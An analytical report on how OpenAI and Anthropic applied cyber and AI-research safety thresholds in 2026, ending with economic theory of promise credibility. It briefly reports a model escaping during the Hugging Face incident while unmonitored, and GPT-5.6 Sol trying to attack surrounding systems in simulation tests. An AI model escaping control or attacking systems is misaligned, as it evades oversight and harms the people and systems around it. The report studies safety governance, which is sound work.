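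On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company "cannot rule out" Critical capability in Astra. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of tests. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and extended monitoring to every use of the model as an agent. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess 'critical’ hacking capabilities* (2026) noted that the company had not specified which of the two Critical conditions Astra might meet. Constantin's *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (2026) reported that Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he was "proud that we are erring on the side of caution".

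On 18 August OpenAI described a broader slowdown in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It said it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on the latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. It also said its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the systems it monitors. OpenAI promised to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described this as a rewrite of a document dating mostly from 2023.

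The threshold was only one cause of this slowdown. OpenAI later explained that the two-week pause had followed the Hugging Face incident. Its chief scientist said the company had underestimated the model that escaped and so had not been running its monitoring on it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). There was also a dispute about who was doing the assessing. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI replied that the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

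On 1 September OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, making it the company's first model to receive that rating. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) outlines the evidence. Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark of exploit development. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 more recent vulnerabilities, on which Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In expert-led assessments, Astra also found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and turned them into working attacks.

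OpenAI handled the benchmark well. It explained why the public score might be misleading, reported it anyway, and added a newer test that pointed the same way. It also interpreted the threshold in a way that was unfavourable to itself. One browser and one operating system are not obviously "many" critical systems, and OpenAI did not show in the post that Astra's exploits covered every level of severity. OpenAI may have had unpublished evidence, but the published evidence left room for a lower rating, and a company that wanted one could have used the phrase that Johnston had identified in July.

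In the same post, OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release. Most users would get a version with restricted cybersecurity abilities. The advanced abilities would go first to a small group of testers, then to users of Daybreak Blue, a programme for defensive security work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the company would not give a release date.

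### The framework that has not appeared

OpenAI does not appear to have published the new Preparedness Framework by late November 2026, so reviewers have had no new thresholds to assess. On 28 September, it wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices", meaning structured arguments for the safety of a training run, which it wants to require before any large run continues. It then announced GPT-6 Cyber, a product for security work, which its *Safety* news page lists under 5 November. On 18 November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, an account of its safeguards from training through release.

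There is, however, a second document whose thresholds can be compared with the old ones. In May 2026, three months after the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, OpenAI published OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its legal obligations in California and the European Union. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The legal document copies the cybersecurity thresholds almost word for word, but not the safeguards attached to them:

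| Subject | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | High: removes bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations | Tier 2: the same, with "substantial capability uplift to small organizations" added |
| Upper threshold | Critical: zero-day exploits for many hardened systems, or novel attacks from a general goal | Tier 3: the same |
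| Required at the lower threshold | High-standard security, misuse safeguards for release, misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use | Mitigations "appropriate" to the model and its use |
| Required at the upper threshold | Halt development until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard | No halt; development may continue if the remaining risk is acceptable |
| A rival's unsafe release | OpenAI may adjust its safeguards under stated conditions | No such clause |
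| Revisions | Safety Advisory Group recommends, leadership decides, review at least yearly | Published list of changes, with reasons, within 30 days of a material update |

The legal document omits both the line at the centre of the February dispute and the promise to halt. OpenAI had not withdrawn either commitment, since the Preparedness Framework remained in force. But OpenAI now names the new document as its framework under California's law, which probably makes it harder to argue that breaking the older promises would be illegal. OpenAI had just faced a legal complaint about a specific safeguard, so it had good reason to prefer the word "appropriate", though it may simply have wanted a legal text without internal rules that go beyond the law.

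### Whether OpenAI switched its measure

The order of events in August and September is strong evidence against metric switching in the Astra verdict. OpenAI announced a rewrite on 18 August, when it already suspected that Astra was Critical. It could have published new wording with a higher bar for Critical first, and then rated Astra as High. Outsiders would have had little evidence of a switch beyond the timing. Instead, OpenAI applied the 2025 wording and published a verdict of Critical, which was less convenient for it.

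The rewrite was no surprise, because OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before a model became Critical, but the update came later than that. The delay made the verdict on Astra more believable, since OpenAI had to judge the model by a text written sixteen months earlier.

The verdict had less effect on what OpenAI had to do. Under the framework, OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model only until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI therefore decides when the halt ends, and it wrote that standard while Astra was on hold. On 28 August it restarted the large training run for future versions of Astra. Four days later it announced together that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient, so at no point did OpenAI publicly call Astra Critical while holding that its safeguards fell short.

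Between 7 August and 1 September, OpenAI's official position was that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. In February, the same degree of doubt had led OpenAI to treat GPT-5.3-Codex as High, with most of the consequences of that rating. With Astra, it paused work that did not meet the stricter controls and continued smaller-scale work. OpenAI could reasonably argue that the stricter controls were the beginning of a Critical standard, so work that met them was allowed. The framework's wording permits that argument, but it would also have permitted much weaker controls.

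The safeguard results have the same weakness. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick a model into helping with attacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, with the usual safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack surrounding systems in 56% of tests and Astra in none. These are large improvements, but the framework calls for an "efficacy threshold" for each safeguard, and OpenAI gave none in the post, leaving the details of its testing to a later system card. Readers of the post could not tell whether a refusal rate of 85% would have delayed the release. Comparing Astra with its predecessor also does not show how much protection a Critical model needs.

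OpenAI delayed Astra, held back its largest training run and spent heavily on monitoring, which is more than a company determined to treat the rating as a formality would have done. But a Critical rating that allows release within weeks is much easier to accept than one that stops a product indefinitely, and it may even be good advertising for a model's abilities. OpenAI's honesty about Astra's capability is therefore only limited evidence of what it would do if an honest verdict meant a year's delay.

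OpenAI now knows how Astra performed, so it can choose the thresholds and safeguards in its rewritten framework with those results in view. To make the change a declared revision, it would have to publish Astra's rating under both the old and new texts, and the safeguards each requires. Its promise to publish changes and reasons within 30 days covers only the legal document. OpenAI has made no such commitment for the Preparedness Framework, which contains the promise to halt development, although it did publish a list of changes to that framework in 2025.

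## Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research, 2025–2026

While OpenAI's rewritten framework remained unpublished, Anthropic was already judging its models by one it had rewritten earlier in 2026. On 10 November, it declared that it had met that framework's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The concern is that models that help build their successors could bring dangerous capabilities faster than anyone can test for them or prepare safeguards. Between 2025 and that declaration, Anthropic changed the threshold's wording, the evidence it relied on, and finally its conclusion about whether the threshold had been met. The evaluation group METR saw enough internal data to compare some of Anthropic's public statements with the underlying figures.

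### Replacing a researcher

In 2025 Anthropic's policy set two levels for automated research. A model reached the lower level if it could fully do the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. It reached the higher level if it could speed up progress enough that one year brought two years' worth at the average 2018–2024 pace.

Research and programming tasks with checkable results could rule out the lower level but not confirm that a model had reached it, because a researcher's job also involves choosing what to work on and noticing when a result is wrong. These tests became less useful as models improved. On LessWrong, *wunan's shortform* quoted a complaint that every AI research test in one of Anthropic's system cards was close to saturation, while the median heavy user reported a doubling of productivity. The complainant suspected that staff had overestimated the effect, but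 thought Anthropic had offered very little evidence against an imminent acceleration.

By the time of Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, most of the tests of autonomous work were saturated. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains that Anthropic then relied on a survey of 16 of its own staff to judge the model.

METR published its review in May. Its researchers thought the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the questions were poorly framed. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative.

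Answers from sixteen people are weak evidence of what Anthropic's researchers think overall. Even if the sixteen had been a random sample and all had answered no, the result would have been compatible, at 95% confidence, with about 17% of researchers holding the opposite view. With fifteen answers the figure is 18%, so the miscounted answer barely changed the strength of the evidence. The miscount reflects worse on the process, because Anthropic filled a gap in its data with the answer that supported its verdict, and readers who saw only the summary could not have noticed.

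METR also objected that Anthropic had asked only about full automation. AI might speed up research a great deal before it could do the whole job, and that could be dangerous too.

METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone, but by May it had results from its own evaluations, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated research in any important field. So Anthropic probably reached the right verdict, but its method might well have given the same verdict for a more dangerous model. METR recommended larger and better-designed surveys, as well as leading indicators, which are measures that move before the finished models show any acceleration.

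### The policy changes of February and July

Version 3 of Anthropic's policy, adopted in February 2026, dropped the company's unilateral commitments to pause. It separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from stricter measures that it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says of the stricter measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). The argument for dropping the commitments resembles the one for OpenAI's escape clause. A developer that stops alone may do little except let a less careful rival take the lead. But OpenAI's clause takes effect only after a rival has released a dangerous system, whereas Anthropic withdrew its commitment in advance.

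Dropping the pause gave Anthropic less reason to switch metrics, because admitting that a threshold had been crossed would now have much milder consequences for the company. For the same reason, an admission became weaker evidence of good faith, as with OpenAI's rating of Astra.

The policy changed again in July, when a version with a new definition of the threshold for AI research took effect. Anthropic announced the change and covered it in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, which also has sections on a new threshold for biological and chemical weapons and new redaction rules. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long commentary on that document, Mowshowitz found the new wording harder to parse than the simpler statement it replaced, but acceptable.

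The July text is harder to satisfy than the 2025 policy in several respects. It has no separate level for a model that can do an entry-level researcher's job. Either a model must be able to stand in for all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or, as before, the pace of progress must double. Anthropic now measures the doubling against the fastest extended progress it has seen without much help from AI, instead of against an average, which would be slower for the same period. AI must also plausibly be responsible for a good part of the doubling.

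There are good reasons for these changes. If a company progresses faster because it bought more chips, that is not self-improvement by its models, and a threshold meant to catch self-improvement should distinguish between the two. The timing is more questionable, because the new wording took effect in July and the August report assessed Anthropic's models as they stood on 15 July, when one of the company's indicators was very close to a doubling. As with Google's recalibration, only assessing the models under both the old and new wording would show whether the change affected the verdict.

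Mowshowitz thinks developers should sometimes be able to loosen a rule, since a company that could never do so would only write lax ones. But he wants the bar for changing a rule to be much higher when a decision under it is pending. If a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, he expects the developer to modify the threshold or find another way around it.

### What has to double

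The current doubling condition contains five separate judgments, and each leaves Anthropic some room.

Anthropic has to measure how fast its models' overall capabilities improve. It notes in the policy that doubling this pace "is not the same idea" as doubling its researchers' productivity. Ajeya Cotra of METR estimates the difference, which is large, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Capabilities grow through more computing power for training and through better methods, which get more out of the same computing power. Suppose each contributes one unit of progress a year. If AI speeds up only the methods, doubling total progress from two units to four requires methods to contribute three units, so they must improve three times as fast. If methods had initially contributed two thirds of progress, they would have to improve two and a half times as fast. To allow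 for some uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

Researchers also need computing power to try out their ideas. In Cotra's simple model, the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of labour and to the square root of experiments. With experiments held constant, making discoveries two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. She thinks the required increase in labour may now be around tenfold, because new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. On this model, a company whose researchers work twice as fast is far below the threshold.

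Anthropic's published productivity figures therefore provide little information about the threshold by themselves. In *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, Anthropic reported that its engineers were contributing eight times as much code per day, but called that almost certainly an overstatement of the real gain. Two months earlier, Anthropic had put the gain in staff productivity from a model called Mythos Preview at about four times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questions what that figure meant. The author thought it very unlikely to be right if it meant that AI was as useful as letting every employee do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking.

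Anthropic compares the current pace both with the pace it would expect without significant AI contributions and with the fastest extended progress it has observed without them. Nobody can observe the first part of this baseline, and the second depends on when AI contributions became "significant" and how long a stretch has to last to count as extended.

Anthropic must then "observe or expect" the doubling. Including expectations makes sense because a model's scores are available only after the research that produced it, so a developer that waited for a clear trend would learn about an acceleration late. But the policy doesn't specify how soon the expected doubling must occur or how confident Anthropic must be that it will.

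The threshold also sets a low standard of proof for attribution, since it only has to be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. Finally, continuing the trend must seem likely to produce still greater acceleration, which excludes a one-time jump.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic published its second risk report on 14 August, covering February to July. The company's best task-based tests had saturated, and ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) observed that Anthropic kept its rating of "low" for automated research with noticeably less conviction. METR (2026) had the same problem in June, when it used 38 of its hardest software tasks in a preliminary evaluation of Claude Mythos 5 and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. Relying partly on information from Anthropic,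 METR judged that the model was roughly on trend and probably could not automate projects lasting several weeks.

Once the tests were no longer useful, the main question became the pace of progress. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic said it believed AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...".

METR read an unredacted version, which was less definite. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the unredacted version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than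 "less than two".

The public sentence was accurate, and Anthropic did not change its metric. But the sentence made an estimate with a wide margin of error sound conclusive. If the standard error were 0.3, a central estimate of 1.97 would leave a 46% chance that the true factor was above 2. Anthropic's belief that the estimate ran high would lower that chance, but not to a small one. A year earlier, when Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 against a cut-off of 2.8, Anthropic had called the result too close and applied the stronger safeguards. In August 2026 its result was much closer to the threshold, but it told the public that the threshold had not been reached.

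METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. However, Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not been crossed by then.

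The August wording has a further problem. "Not yet" addresses only whether Anthropic had observed a doubling, while the policy also covers whether it expected one. With its leading indicator at 1.97 and rising, Anthropic would have needed some reason not to expect a doubling. It may have had one, since it was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the speed-up in 2025, and it may have thought the trend would flatten. Still, the "observe" and "expect" tests can give opposite results on the same data, and the policy does not stop a developer from emphasizing one in August and the other in November.

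The next threshold report raised a similar question about baselines. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, Anthropic rated the risk as low partly because the model's ability to accelerate research was "in line with current trends". This comparison shows that the model was not a sudden jump. But a trend can itself speed up, so the comparison cannot show how far the whole series had moved from the pace before AI contributed.

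### METR's estimate and the choice of baseline

On the same day as its review, METR published a much larger study of Anthropic's pace. METR's staff had worked on it for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, using internal data on benchmarks, computing power and headcount, along with about fifteen interviews. Anthropic let METR use its models for free but did not pay it, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) records.

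Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The public evidence comes from the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. The index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied other choices, such as its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

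The figure also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that an earlier Anthropic system card had put it at about 1.7, and that adding recent models used only inside the company raised it to 1.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR offered two explanations for the lower number. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the company's later gains, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

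| What someone measured | Compared with | Factor | Has the pace doubled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One leading indicator, private August report | Anthropic's own baseline | 1.97 | Just short |
| AECI, as in an earlier system card | Anthropic's earlier models | about 1.7 | No |
| AECI with recent internal models | March 2024 to October 2025 | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) | Just short, could be either |
| The same, with other analysis choices | the same period | 1.1 to 2.9 | Depends on the choice |
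| The index with all developers' models | earlier progress | 1.4 | No |
| METR's overall judgment | March 2024 to October 2025 | about 2 (1.3 or 3 no surprise) | About even |
| Staff polls on their own speed | working without the model | about 12 | Yes, but of a different quantity |

Small changes to the baseline would change the answer. The factor of 1.9 would be 2.0 if Anthropic's progress before October 2025 had been 5% slower than METR estimated, and 1.7 if it had been 10% faster. METR noted that Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which could make the later rise look larger than it is. The policy also uses a different baseline from METR's. If Anthropic ever had a faster extended period than the one METR used, the factor under the policy is lower than 1.9. But AI may already have been helping noticeably in 2025, in which case the pace without AI was slower than METR's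 baseline and the factor is higher.

The result also depends on how much of the acceleration is attributed to AI. METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that about 80% of the current acceleration is due to AI, and it thinks other factors probably played a large role when the acceleration began. If AI accounts for 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7. METR's guess is enough to meet the attribution requirement in Anthropic's policy, which is only that AI plausibly explain a substantial part of the acceleration, but it would not be enough if AI had to produce the whole doubling.

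Cotra compared METR's study with the policy and concluded that the threshold "has already been crossed". She had not worked on the study or seen the redacted evidence. Her reading is natural if one takes METR's overall judgment as the measure and the period before October 2025 as the policy's baseline. A reader who uses the index alone gets 1.9 and can argue that the threshold has not been crossed. Anthropic had not published a rule for deciding which number counts.

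The measurements are unlikely to become much easier. On 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's latest evaluations of public models and reported that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

### From "may imminently meet" to "met"

Anthropic's change of verdict appeared in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the paperwork for selling its shares to the public. The company filed the statement on 26 October and amended it twice over the next fifteen days. Each version includes a paragraph on risks to investors that discusses the pace of AI research.

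In October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had happened in the past. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic also wrote that internal estimates and expectations for future models suggested that "we may imminently meet" the policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress. On 10 November it wrote that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". It based the determination on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. It also removed a sentence saying that none of its current models exceeded the threshold.

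Under the "observe or expect" rule, a company that expects a doubling soon has already met the condition, so the phrase "may imminently meet" is an awkward fit. The wording of 2 November was right if Anthropic thought a doubling was only possible, but if it thought one was likely, the policy already required it to conclude that the condition was met. Anthropic did not state how confident it was on either date, so outsiders cannot tell whether it changed its forecast in those eight days or only its interpretation of the rule.

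On 9 November, between the two amendments, Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In it, the company said it did not believe this model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, Anthropic told investors that the threshold had been met.

Both statements can be true because the card is about what one model can do now, while the filing is about the pace across a series of models, including ones that Anthropic has not finished. Anthropic did not think Mythos 5.2 was close to replacing its research staff. In an outside evaluation, METR (2026) also considered the model unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, though a substantial step above its predecessor on tasks with verifiable results. A model can fall short of a threshold even when the trend across models suggests that a later one will reach it.

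The doubling condition concerns the pace of progress across a series of models, so a verdict on a single model cannot settle it. A reader who opened only the system card on 9 November would have seen the condition reported as "not met", although the card was badly placed to judge it. METR's contribution to the card consisted of observations from 23 September, which METR had prepared before it finished its larger study. METR referred readers to that study for a broader view. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, accepted Anthropic's verdict on biological weapons and tentatively accepted its rating for misalignment, but objected to its verdict on the doubling condition. He cited METR's estimate of 1.9, published only days earlier.

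Anthropic also chose a poor place to report the verdict: a paragraph in a prospectus, where the most likely readers were investors and their lawyers. Zinner looked for a separate announcement on the company's news and policy pages two days after the second amendment and found none. Shareholders can sue a company that leaves a known risk out of a prospectus, which may explain why the frankest statement appeared there and not in a threshold report.

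The episode is still some evidence that Anthropic would accept an unwelcome verdict. Mowshowitz had predicted in August that developers would rewrite thresholds that their models technically crossed. Anthropic could have defended "not met" for months longer, because its measured factor was just under 2, its baseline was open to argument and its rule was loose. Instead, it applied the clause on expectations and found the threshold met, shortly before the share sale. However, the verdict may have been less unwelcome than it seems. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on 12 September for the whole industry to slow down. A finding that AI was speeding up research supported his argument.

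### The redacted evidence and the consequences of crossing

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's publications, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether that material mattered. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details were confidential and could help its competitors go faster.

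Anthropic's reason for the redactions is serious and not only commercial. If the danger is that AI research speeds up everywhere, publishing details of how one company sped up could add to it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its responsible scaling officer, agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research. METR recorded the company's reason without endorsing it, and noted that readers had to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal".

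The redactions affect the November determination more than they affect METR's estimate. Readers can examine the public index scores behind the 1.9 figure, but the determination rests on expectations, and METR lists "forecasts of metrics for future models" among the things it could not communicate. Anthropic did not tell investors which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. It would be hard to show that a developer had got such a determination wrong, whichever way it went. If the doubling fails to appear, Anthropic can say that its forecast was reasonable at the time, and nobody outside the company can compare the forecast with the result.

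Without METR's access, nobody outside Anthropic would have known that "not yet by a factor of 2" stood for a central estimate just under 2. But the public didn't learn this until November, almost three months after the report and nearly four months after the date the report described. If the pace of progress had doubled, a four-month delay would cover as much progress as eight months did before.

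Anthropic's policy sets out plans, but crossing the threshold did not commit the company to stop anything. The company intends to record critical activity in AI development and use AI to search those records for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or models. It plans ambitious research on security and systematic checks of whether its models' aims are sound. It also wants its own testers to become better at finding ways around its safeguards than all outside participants in its bug-bounty programmes combined. It will describe progress in its risk reports, which outside reviewers will examine.

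In its 10 November filing, Anthropic wrote that it was still assessing the data and "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold, and promised further reports. An if-then policy should have settled those implications beforehand. Anthropic had settled some of them, but only as aims without deadlines tied to that finding. An outsider who accepts that the threshold was met on 10 November therefore has no fixed date for checking whether the company has done what it planned.

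## Why a promise may not be believed: the theory of monetary credibility

A safety threshold is a promise about a later decision. The promise is easy to make, but by the time a model reaches the threshold, the developer may have spent heavily on the model and have customers waiting. Economists have studied such promises since the 1970s, mainly those of central banks to keep inflation low. They found that a promise of this kind can fail even when the people making it are honest and competent, because everyone else can foresee what those people will want to do later.

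### Plans that nobody will want to carry out

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, described what economists now call time inconsistency, in which the plan that is best today is no longer best when the time comes to act. One of their examples is a flood plain. A government would prefer that nobody build houses there, so it announces that it will not pay for dams and levees. But once the houses are standing, protecting them is better than letting them flood. People foresee this and build, and the government pays for the dams. Patents raise the same problem. Once an invention exists, society gains if everyone can copy it, but inventors would do little work if they expected the government to cancel their patents.

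Kydland and Prescott reduced the problem to two periods. In each period, the government chooses a policy and people make a decision. Since people look ahead, their first decision depends partly on the policy they expect in the second period. By the second period that decision has already been made, so a government that does whatever is best at that point ignores the influence its policy had on the first decision. The best overall plan takes that influence into account. The two approaches lead to the same policy only if people's early decisions do not respond to later policy, or if the response does not affect welfare.

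Earlier advocates of fixed rules, such as Milton Friedman, had argued that policymakers know too little about the timing and size of their policies' effects. Kydland and Prescott's argument applies even to a policymaker who knows both and is not "stupid or evil". It doesn't depend on a conflict of interest either. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, stressed that the result holds even in a society of identical households. The committee that awarded Kydland and Prescott the economics Nobel Prize (2004) noted that the problem affects many kinds of policy, including taxation.

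Their main example was inflation. Firms and workers set prices and wages according to the inflation they expect. If inflation turns out higher than they expected, unemployment falls for a while below its natural rate, the level it would otherwise settle at. A central bank that has persuaded everyone to expect stable prices can therefore reduce unemployment by letting prices rise. But people understand this, so they expect inflation from the start, and the country ends up with inflation and no reduction in unemployment.

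### The promise in numbers

Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, turned this into a model simple enough to work by hand. In each period the central bank chooses inflation, π, after people have formed their expectation of it, πᵉ. It wants to keep the following loss as small as possible:

loss = ½π² − b(π − πᵉ)

The first term is the harm from inflation, which grows faster as inflation rises. The second is the benefit of unexpected inflation, and b measures the value of that benefit. (Barro and Gordon also put a weight on the first term, which is set to 1 here.) Surprise inflation lowers unemployment and reduces the real value of government debt. Barro and Gordon calculated that, with American public debt at about $1 trillion in 1981, one extra percentage point of surprise inflation was worth about $10 billion to the government. They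 assumed that the central bank shares the preferences of a typical citizen, so the model does not depend on the bank having bad motives.

Suppose b = 2. If the central bank takes expectations as given, its best choice is π = 2, where the harm from a little more inflation just equals the benefit. The loss then depends on what people expected:

| | People expect 0 | People expect 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Central bank delivers 0 | 0 | 4 |
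| Central bank delivers 2 | −2 | 2 |

If people believe a promise of zero inflation and the central bank keeps it, the loss is 0. If they believe it and the central bank breaks it, the loss is 2 − 4 = −2, a net gain. But in both columns the loss is 2 lower when the central bank inflates, so people who understand its position will expect inflation of 2. The inflation then surprises nobody, and the loss is 2. This equilibrium without commitment is worse than a believed and kept promise, although the central bank made the best available choice at every step.

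In the remaining cell, people expect 2 and the central bank delivers 0. Prices and wages are then too high for the amount of money in circulation, the economy slumps, and the loss is 4. Credibility is worth so much because an institution the public no longer trusts loses more by keeping its word than by breaking it.

### What fear of losing trust can enforce

A central bank that faces the same choice repeatedly has something to lose by breaking its promise. Suppose people believe its promise of zero until it breaks the promise once, and never believe it again. Breaking the promise gains the bank 2 now but raises its loss from 0 to 2 in every later period. The bank weighs a loss one period ahead at δ, the discount factor, times the same loss now. The later losses therefore add up to 2δ + 2δ² + 2δ³ + …, which equals 2δ/(1 − δ). The bank keeps its promise if this sum is at least 2, which requires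 δ to be at least one half.

The standard of one half is harder to meet when people adjust slowly, because a period in this model lasts as long as the central bank can benefit from a surprise before they adjust. An institution that gives next year's losses 85% of the weight of this year's meets the standard comfortably if people notice a breach and adjust within a year. If they need five years, its discount factor per period is 0.85^5, or about 0.44, and it breaks its promise.

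The size of b does not affect the one-half result, because a stronger temptation also makes the distrustful outcome worse, but a temporary rise in b does. If b is 4 in this period and everyone expects it to return to 2, a surprise gains 8 while the later losses stay the same, so the promise holds only if the discount factor is at least 0.8. Barro and Gordon name wars and recessions as times when b is high. A reputation strong enough for ordinary years may therefore fail in a war or recession, when people most need to rely on it.

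They mainly analysed a milder punishment, in which people withhold their trust for one period and then restore it. That is never enough to support a promise of zero, since a loss of 2 next period always weighs less than a gain of 2 now:

| How long distrust lasts after a breach | Lowest discount factor at which a promise of zero holds |
|---|---|
| One period | none below 1 |
| Two periods | 0.62 |
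| Three periods | 0.54 |
| Forever | 0.50 |

With one period of distrust, the central bank can still keep a less ambitious promise. The lowest inflation it can credibly announce is 2(1 − δ)/(1 + δ), which is about 0.67 when the discount factor is one half and about 0.11 when it is 0.9. A central bank can do considerable damage by promising too much. If it promises zero inflation and nobody believes it, the loss returns to 2, compared with only 0.22 if it promises 0.67 and people believe it.

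Reputation has two weaknesses as a solution to the credibility problem. First, it fails if everyone knows when the last period will be. The central bank would cheat in that period, so it would have no trust to protect in the period before and would cheat then too, and so on back to the start. Second, the model doesn't determine how long distrust lasts, and Barro and Gordon admitted that they had no satisfactory way to choose among the many possible answers.

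Past good conduct may also prove less than it seems to. Barro (1986), in *Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy with Incomplete Information*, supposed that some policymakers are committed to low inflation and others are not, and that the public cannot tell them apart. The uncommitted ones then have a reason to imitate the committed ones for a while, because this makes a later burst of unexpected inflation more effective. The public therefore stays suspicious, and committed policymakers deliver lower inflation than it expects, possibly for a long time, which harms the economy.

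### Delegation, contracts and escape clauses

Kydland and Prescott proposed a legal remedy, with rules simple enough that any deviation would be obvious. They suggested that a legislature could make new rules take effect only after two years. A government could still change its policy, but not in time to exploit expectations people had already formed. Later economists looked for arrangements that would leave the central bank free to respond to events.

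Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, proposed appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does. If the appointee gives the harm from inflation twice the weight society does, their best choice of inflation in the worked model falls from 2 to 1, and society's loss falls from 2 to one half. In that model, society would want someone who cared only about inflation. Rogoff's model also includes shocks to the economy, such as a sudden rise in costs, and such an appointee would let employment swing too widely in response. The ideal central banker therefore gives inflation a large but finite weight.

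This cure works only if the government cannot overrule its appointee when it regrets the choice. Rogoff (2021) recalls in *Risks to Central-Bank Independence* that referees raised this objection to his earlier paper, calling independence a veil that a government could strip away whenever convenient. He answers that an institution can create enough friction to matter even if a determined government could eventually abolish it.

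A performance contract changes the central banker's incentives without changing who holds the job. Walsh (1995), in *Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers*, showed that the government can remove the bias towards inflation by tying the central banker's reward to actual inflation. In the worked model, the right penalty is 2 for each point of inflation, which adds 2π to the central banker's loss. This exactly cancels the benefit of more inflation, so the central banker's best choice is zero inflation whatever people expect. Because the penalty doesn't prescribe a particular action, the central banker can still respond to shocks.

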